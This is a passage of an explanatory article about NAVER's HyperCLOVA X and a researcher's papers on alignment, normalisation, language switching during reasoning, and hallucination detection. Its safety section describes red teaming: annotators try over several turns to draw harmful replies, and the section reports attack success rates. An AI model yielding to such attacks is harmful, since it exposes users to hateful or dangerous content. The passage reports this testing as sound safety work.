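The team also studied how much Korean is needed for instruction tuning. They trained HCX-S on 10,000 English examples, then repeated the training with some of them translated into Korean. Translating 50 examples raised its score on Korean requests by nearly 13 points on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. HCX-S had already learned Korean in pretraining, so those examples probably taught it to use that knowledge to answer requests. It scored best in each language when trained on a mixture of the two.

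### Safety testing

The team set out nine kinds of content that HyperCLOVA X should not produce, including hate, stereotypes, dangerous advice, private information and misinformation. The team's principles also rule out biased opinions on politics or religion, and language that might lead users to mistake the model for a human with feelings.

The team used red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model give harmful answers so that developers can fix the faults. Annotators received a topic and a general approach, and wrote to several versions of HyperCLOVA X at once. They graded each reply from 0 to 7, mainly for safety, and gave the more helpful of two equally safe replies the higher grade. If no reply earned full marks, the annotator wrote a better one. The conversation then continued from the most harmful reply, for up to seven turns.

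This procedure produced two kinds of training data. Three replies graded 6, 4 and 1, for example, form three pairs of a better and a worse reply, which can train the reward model. The annotator's own reply becomes an example for instruction tuning. A model could learn from such data to refuse everything, so annotators were instructed to give objective information or suggest an alternative where possible. The team acknowledged that the work could harm annotators' mental health and let them change roles or stop.

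The automatic tests gave mixed results. In the toxicity tests, models completed the beginnings of sentences and online comments, and Perspective API rated the text's toxicity from 0 to 1. The bias tests asked questions that the text did not answer, such as which of two people had done something. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks a person may be relying on a stereotype. EEVE's makers built it from SOLAR, another model.

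| Test | HCX-S | HCX-L | SOLAR 10.7B | EEVE 10.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity in English (lower is better) | 0.080 | 0.055 | 0.046 | 0.067 |
| Toxicity in Korean (lower is better) | 0.163 | 0.145 | rarely wrote Korean | 0.116 |
| Bias questions in English (% correct) | 58.3 | 85.4 | 91.7 | 50.6 |
| Bias questions in Korean (% correct) | 39.5 | 73.7 | 41.0 | 27.2 |

The team concluded that HyperCLOVA X did best on Korean toxicity once quality was taken into account, because its rivals' replies were ungrammatical or unrelated to the context. They also noticed that Perspective API gives Korean text higher toxicity scores than the same content in English. This may explain why Korean scores were high in general, but not why EEVE, which also replied in Korean, scored lower than HyperCLOVA X. Poor quality is a more plausible explanation for EEVE's lower score, because a reply unrelated to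 a hostile comment is rarely hostile itself. In one example, HCX-S completed a remark about slapping young people by encouraging the slap, while HCX-L's completion criticised violent language.

HCX-L's result on the Korean bias questions is stronger, since no other model tested got even half of them right. Its wrong answers usually followed the stereotype, though. The published bias score implies that about 23 percent of all its answers matched the stereotype and only 3 percent went against it.

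Human testers found the smaller model, HCX-S, safer than HCX-L, although HCX-L had looked safer on every automatic test in the table. They held 339 adversarial conversations in Korean and graded the replies from 0 (harmful) to 7 (safe). HCX-S averaged 4.21, HCX-L 3.82 and GPT-4 4.23. These averages are not far above the middle of the scale, so none of the three models was reliably safe under attack. In a separate test with 305 prepared attack dialogues, the attacks succeeded 5.93 percent of the time against HCX-S and 7.42 percent against HCX-L. The difference is only about five dialogues, but it also favors HCX-S. The automatic tests evidently missed something that mattered to the human testers.

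### Yoo's public statements

NAVER promoted HyperCLOVA X as "sovereign AI". In Futurium, NAVER Cloud defined this as AI that a country or company can fully own and control. NAVER Cloud (2026) later also emphasized understanding a country's language, culture and values. In the press release about the technical report, Yoo said the tests confirmed that a model made for one region could reach "a certain level of proficiency" in other languages, and that HyperCLOVA X showed "the expansive potential of sovereign AI to adapt across diverse contexts".

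The evidence supports the cautious first half of this claim. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, HCX-L averaged 61 percent over six Asian languages, compared with 58 for SOLAR and 33 for guessing. The pretraining text included some material in other languages, so the model was not relying on Korean and English alone. The tests do not measure ownership or control, the other part of the company's idea. Sung Nako, not Yoo, spoke in the same release of using the experience to build AI for other countries.

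In the interview, Yoo compared language models to mobile phones, which changed people's lives by becoming indispensable. He said it would be "of tremendous value" if NAVER's model could raise human productivity or Korea's economy by at least one percent. He offered this as a hope and did not estimate how likely it was.

Yoo also said that "NAVER equals Korea's AI competitiveness", and that this gave him a sense of responsibility. The claim is striking from an employee, since the technical report compared HyperCLOVA X with models from other Korean developers. His published remarks about HyperCLOVA X concern its usefulness and its competitors, and the danger he described was that NAVER would fall behind ChatGPT. The statements about safety in the press releases came from NAVER and Sung.

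## Research on alignment and reasoning from 2023, and current position

The reward model behind HyperCLOVA X was trained on human comparisons of answers, which take a great deal of paid work. Yoo co-wrote two papers, in 2023 and 2024, on ways to make this kind of training cheaper. Other researchers led both, and Yoo was sixth of seven authors on the first and fifth of six on the second. Both papers list him at NAVER Cloud and Seoul National University's AI Center.

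### Comparisons without people

In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) replaced human choices between answers with the assumption that a large model with a good prompt will probably answer a request better than a small model with a poor one. A program can therefore label which answer is better without analyzing the text of either.

The team used Meta's LLaMA models, which had only been pretrained. Five set-ups each answered about 10,000 machine-written requests, and the team ranked the answers by which set-up produced them. The last column comes from a later check, in which GPT-4 compared each set-up with Alpaca, a model trained on the output of OpenAI's InstructGPT.

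| Assumed rank | Parameters | Examples in the prompt | Wins over Alpaca, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 billion | 3, from a new prompt | 77 |
| 2 | 30 billion | 5, from an older prompt | 39 |
| 3 | 13 billion | 3, from the older prompt | 17 |
| 4 | 7 billion | 3, from the older prompt | 12 |
| 5 | 7 billion | 1, from the older prompt | 12 |

The guess is often wrong for a particular pair, so the team filtered the pairs. They dropped answers with phrases such as "I don't know", and pairs in which the supposedly better answer was both shorter than the other and well below average length. They also kept only pairs that a second reward model ranked the same way. That model was trained on data from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site whose users vote on answers. The team then trained the main reward model on the remaining pairs, about 13,700 in all.

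Next, the top-ranked set-up generated four answers to each request, and the reward model was used to select the best. About 20,000 conversations made this way served as instruction-tuning data for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. That model then underwent reinforcement learning against the same reward model, with a penalty for drift like the one in HyperCLOVA X's training.

The finished model, ALMoST, chose the more helpful, harmless or honest of two answers in 68.8 percent of 221 test cases, compared with 62.9 percent for Alpaca and 74.7 percent for Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations. Human judges comparing answers to 80 questions preferred ALMoST to Alpaca 55 percent of the time. They preferred ALMoST to Vicuna in a quarter of comparisons and Vicuna to ALMoST in half.

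The table supports the assumed ranking at the top but not at the bottom, where going from one example to three made no difference. The prompt also mattered more than model size. The smallest LLaMA won 52 comparisons with the new prompt, more than the largest did with the older prompt. The method therefore works only if someone already knows which prompt is good.

The method also relied on human judgement more than its description suggests. On a set of human comparisons from Anthropic, the reward model agreed with people 65.2 percent of the time, as often as one trained on 11,738 of those comparisons. But the model trained only on StackExchange users' votes reached 63.7 percent, so the artificial comparisons added only 1.5 points. Without the filter for short answers, agreement fell to 55.5 percent, while always choosing the longer answer would have scored 59.4 percent. Sungdong Kim and colleagues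 also reported that the final model lost some general ability, as measured by tests of knowledge and word prediction.

### One model that answers and judges

ALMoST still needed a separate model to score the answers. In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used a single model to both write and score answers. Sangkyu Lee of Yonsei University did the work during an internship at NAVER Cloud.

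Reinforcement learning from human feedback normally keeps three models in memory: the one in training, a frozen copy of its starting point, and the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and learns from a fixed list of compared answers, but the model then gets no feedback on what it currently writes.

The new method, SELF-JUDGE, starts with instruction tuning on two kinds of task. Some are ordinary requests. Others show a request with two answers, A and B, and the model learns to reply with the letter of the better one. The team then makes a copy of the model and freezes it as the judge. For each new request, the model in training writes two answers and the frozen copy picks a winner. It reads them in both orders, because such judges tend to favour whichever answer stands in a certain position. The model in training then minimises the DPO loss,

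−log σ(β · log(π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − β · log(π(l | x) / π₀(l | x)))

where w is the winning answer, l the losing one, π the model in training and π₀ the frozen copy. At the start π and π₀ are equal and the loss is 0.69. If the winner becomes four times as probable as before and the loser half as probable, the loss falls to 0.59 with β = 0.1.

Lee and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Each score is the percentage of 805 questions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's.

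| Method | Models in memory | Trained on human comparisons | Trained on GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 1 | 24.75 | 68.99 |
| DPO | 2 | 35.14 | 80.25 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 3 | 33.46 | 71.68 |
| SELF-JUDGE | 2 | 44.88 | 80.75 |

SELF-JUDGE scored almost ten points higher than DPO on the first dataset but only half a point higher on the second, so its advantage over the simpler method depends heavily on the data. Fresh answers seem to explain the first result, because the same starting model scored only 28.57 when the team trained it on the fixed list.

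After training, the model can also judge its own answers. Generating 16 answers and choosing among them in a knockout tournament raised its score on the second dataset from 80.75 to 84.47. A version trained to judge by stated principles and explain its choices reached 88.39.

The method assumes that the judge evaluates new answers correctly. On held-out comparisons, it matched the human choice 67.8 percent of the time, slightly more often than a separate reward model (66.1 percent). It was still wrong in about a third of cases, and because it is frozen, training can keep rewarding the same mistakes. GPT-4 graded the tests and had also supplied the ratings in the second dataset, so the high scores there may partly reflect GPT-4's preferences. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that the method needs an existing set of comparisons and that they had not focused on safety.

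### Where to normalise

Some of Yoo's later work dealt with the design of the neural network. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a detail of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Yoo is the last author and co-corresponding author with Jinwoo Shin of KAIST, a South Korean university.

A Transformer passes a list of numbers x through many layers. In each layer, a module F computes a change and adds it to x. Layer normalisation rescales numbers to a standard size, and designers have put it in different places. The table gives the formula for each arrangement and its average score on five tests of common sense and basic science, at three model sizes.

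| Arrangement | Output of the layer | 0.4 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | Norm(x + F(x)) | 42.5 | 45.5 | 46.5 |
| Pre-LN | x + F(Norm(x)) | 49.7 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Peri-LN | x + Norm(F(Norm(x))) | 51.6 | 56.6 | 58.6 |

Post-LN keeps x at a constant size, but the repeated rescaling can weaken the training signal on its way back to the early layers. Pre-LN leaves that path open. However, nothing limits the output of F, so large values can enter x and stay there. Peri-LN limits how much each layer adds. If the normalised output has variance c, then

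Var(next x) ≈ Var(x) + c

With a starting variance of 1 and c = 1, the variance is 49 after 48 layers. If it grew by 20 percent per layer instead, it would pass 6,000. Very large numbers can exceed the range the hardware can represent and make training unstable.

Google's Gemma 2 and the open model OLMo 2 already used this arrangement. Jeonghoon Kim and his co-authors named it Peri-LN and explained it. They trained each model on 30 billion tokens from five random starting points. Peri-LN had fewer sudden jumps in the training signal, and its scores varied much less between runs. The averages exclude runs that broke down, mostly with Pre-LN, so they understate the difference in reliability. Still, 3.2 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens are small by commercial standards.

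*HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), NAVER's report on its first HyperCLOVA X model built mainly for reasoning, describes a larger test, with 8 billion parameters. Peri-LN again trained more smoothly than Pre-LN, and NAVER adopted it for THINK. The report also says that Peri-LN's average training loss was 15 percent lower in the same time. That difference is surprisingly large, since Jeonghoon Kim and colleagues had found one of about 3 percent at every size. Jumps in the Pre-LN run's loss may have inflated its average.

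NAVER has not used Peri-LN consistently since then. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think*, NAVER's January 2026 report on a later model, describes normalisation before each module, as in Pre-LN.

### Reasoning that changes language

THINK can write out its reasoning before it answers. NAVER trained this ability with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answers, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The model generates several solutions to the same problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable.

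THINK scored 69.7 percent on KMMLU, the Korean knowledge test that Yoo had helped to create, against 63.5 for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. It scored 83.2 on questions from the Korean university entrance exam, slightly below the 84.7 of another Alibaba model, QwQ-32B. NAVER called the rival models "similarly sized" but left THINK's size blank in the table of results. In its own test runs, NAVER also cut off reasoning at 4,096 tokens, which may have held back models that reason at greater length.

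Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, studied what happens when a program checks only the final answer and not the language of the reasoning. They first released the paper in June 2025 as *Cross-lingual Collapse*, with Yoo as last author. The figures here come from the retitled version.

Suppose a model gets an arithmetic problem in Ukrainian and writes eight solutions, six in Ukrainian and two that switch to English. If only one of the Ukrainian solutions is correct but both English ones are, training reinforces the English solutions more consistently. The next batch then contains more English, which strengthens the shift further.

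The team used GPT-4o to translate a collection of school arithmetic problems into five languages and trained three small models on them. These are some of the results before and after training:

| Model | Language of the problems | Correct answers (%) | Words in that language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | Korean | 6.6 → 46.5 | 93.7 → 14.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Korean | 46.8 → 61.3 | 90.5 → 82.4 |
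| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Ukrainian | 53.8 → 70.9 | 82.9 → 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Thai | 58.3 → 74.6 | 94.2 → 84.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Korean | 38.7 → 42.2 | 96.7 → 94.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Ukrainian | 34.8 → 39.7 | 98.8 → 99.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Thai | 36.6 → 68.3 | 87.2 → 8.3 |

OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English text, switched to English in all five languages. Park and colleagues concluded that models are more likely to switch out of languages with less training text. Consistent with this, the other two models, Llama and Qwen, largely stayed in Chinese and Japanese. But Llama switched out of Ukrainian and not Thai, while Qwen switched out of Thai and not Ukrainian, so the amount of training text cannot be the whole explanation.

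Training on harder problems can also cause the switch to English. Qwen kept reasoning in Korean when the team trained it on school arithmetic alone. After they added harder problems, the share of Korean words on competition-style problems fell from 86.5 to 2.1 percent, and accuracy rose from 27.1 to 46.7 percent. The model also drifted into English on general-knowledge questions in Korean, but gained only about two points there.

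The remedies reduced accuracy. For Llama in Ukrainian, making sampling less random during training kept 81 percent of the words in Ukrainian, but accuracy on the arithmetic was 65.6 percent instead of 70.9. Mixing four languages kept 80 percent and cut accuracy to 63.5. Directly rewarding the model for staying in the right language also prevented the switch but lost part of the accuracy gain. Park and colleagues call this a persistent trade-off, though it is not universal, since Llama's accuracy in Thai rose by 16 points with little change of language.

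The switch matters to anyone who wants to check the model's reasoning. When NAVER trained THINK, it included a reward based on the share of characters in the prompt's language. NAVER reports that this improved multilingual reasoning and does not mention any loss of accuracy. The shared idea does not show that Yoo brought it into the product.

### Catching false statements

Language models also state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) looked for hallucinations in text of unknown source, such as a blog post. Joosung Lee is the first author, and Yoo is again the last.

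Their method relies on the tendency of one false sentence to lead to others. If a text wrongly says that a bridge opened in 1902, the next sentence might describe its centenary in 2002. The program prompts a second model, the detector, to write several possible next sentences. It then gives the detector each continuation along with the original sentence and asks whether the original is accurate. It scores each answer 0 for false, 1 for true or 0.5 for unclear, and averages these to get the sentence's final score.

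The team added these continuations to three ways of checking a sentence. One asks the detector whether the sentence is true. SelfCheckGPT compares the sentence with alternative versions of the whole passage, and SC looks for contradictions between the sentence and alternative versions of it. The figures are AUROC scores averaged over six datasets. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a detector ranks a random true sentence above a random false one, so guessing gives 50.

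| Detector | Asking directly | SelfCheckGPT | SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1, 8 billion | 68.9 → 71.1 | 73.5 → 74.8 | 65.7 → 70.8 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 59.9 → 63.2 | 69.4 → 72.4 | 65.4 → 67.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 67.4 → 69.4 | 66.7 → 67.3 | 54.9 → 60.8 |

All nine averages rose, as did 50 of the 54 results on single datasets. The improvement is consistent but usually small. Even the best combination ranks a true and a false sentence in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, which is too often for a newspaper or a hospital to rely on it alone.

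Some of the labels are also doubtful, because four of the datasets count a sentence as false if it contradicts a second version, even though the second version may be the wrong one. The detector's continuations can also be useless. Qwen's, for example, were often only "Sure!". Joosung Lee and colleagues stress that the continuations need only correlate with falsehood to be useful, and that their results do not show that one false sentence causes the next.

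### Collaborators and current position

dblp lists five new preprints by Yoo in 2025, and he is the last author of all of them. In this field the last place often goes to a senior researcher who guided the work, though the order alone does not prove what he did. Jeonghoon Kim and Cheonbok Park each worked on four of the five. Since 2023 Yoo has been first author only on the HyperCLOVA X technical report. He also worked regularly with Jung Hyun Lee and Dongsoo Lee on compressing language models, and with Taeuk Kim, his co-author from his doctoral years.

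Yoo's last confirmed role is Research Lead for the April 2024 HyperCLOVA X technical report. The latest dated evidence of his employer is the July 2025 hallucination paper, which lists a NAVER e-mail address for him but no job title. dblp lists one later paper, from October 2025. His profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, lists several NAVER groups, including NAVER Foundation Research, but no job title or dates. Whether he still works at NAVER in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

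NAVER Cloud has made HyperCLOVA X more open by releasing the weights of HyperCLOVA X 32B Think under a licence that allows commercial use on certain conditions. The model takes in images as well as text and was trained partly for tasks that require outside tools. NAVER prepared some of the training text with NeMo Curator, data-processing software from the American chip company NVIDIA. It also took the design of the image component from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and adapted another Qwen model to filter Korean documents, so its "sovereign" AI builds partly on foreign work. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* reports strong results in Korean against models of comparable size. The report dates from January 2026, so it does not show how the model ranks at the end of that year.
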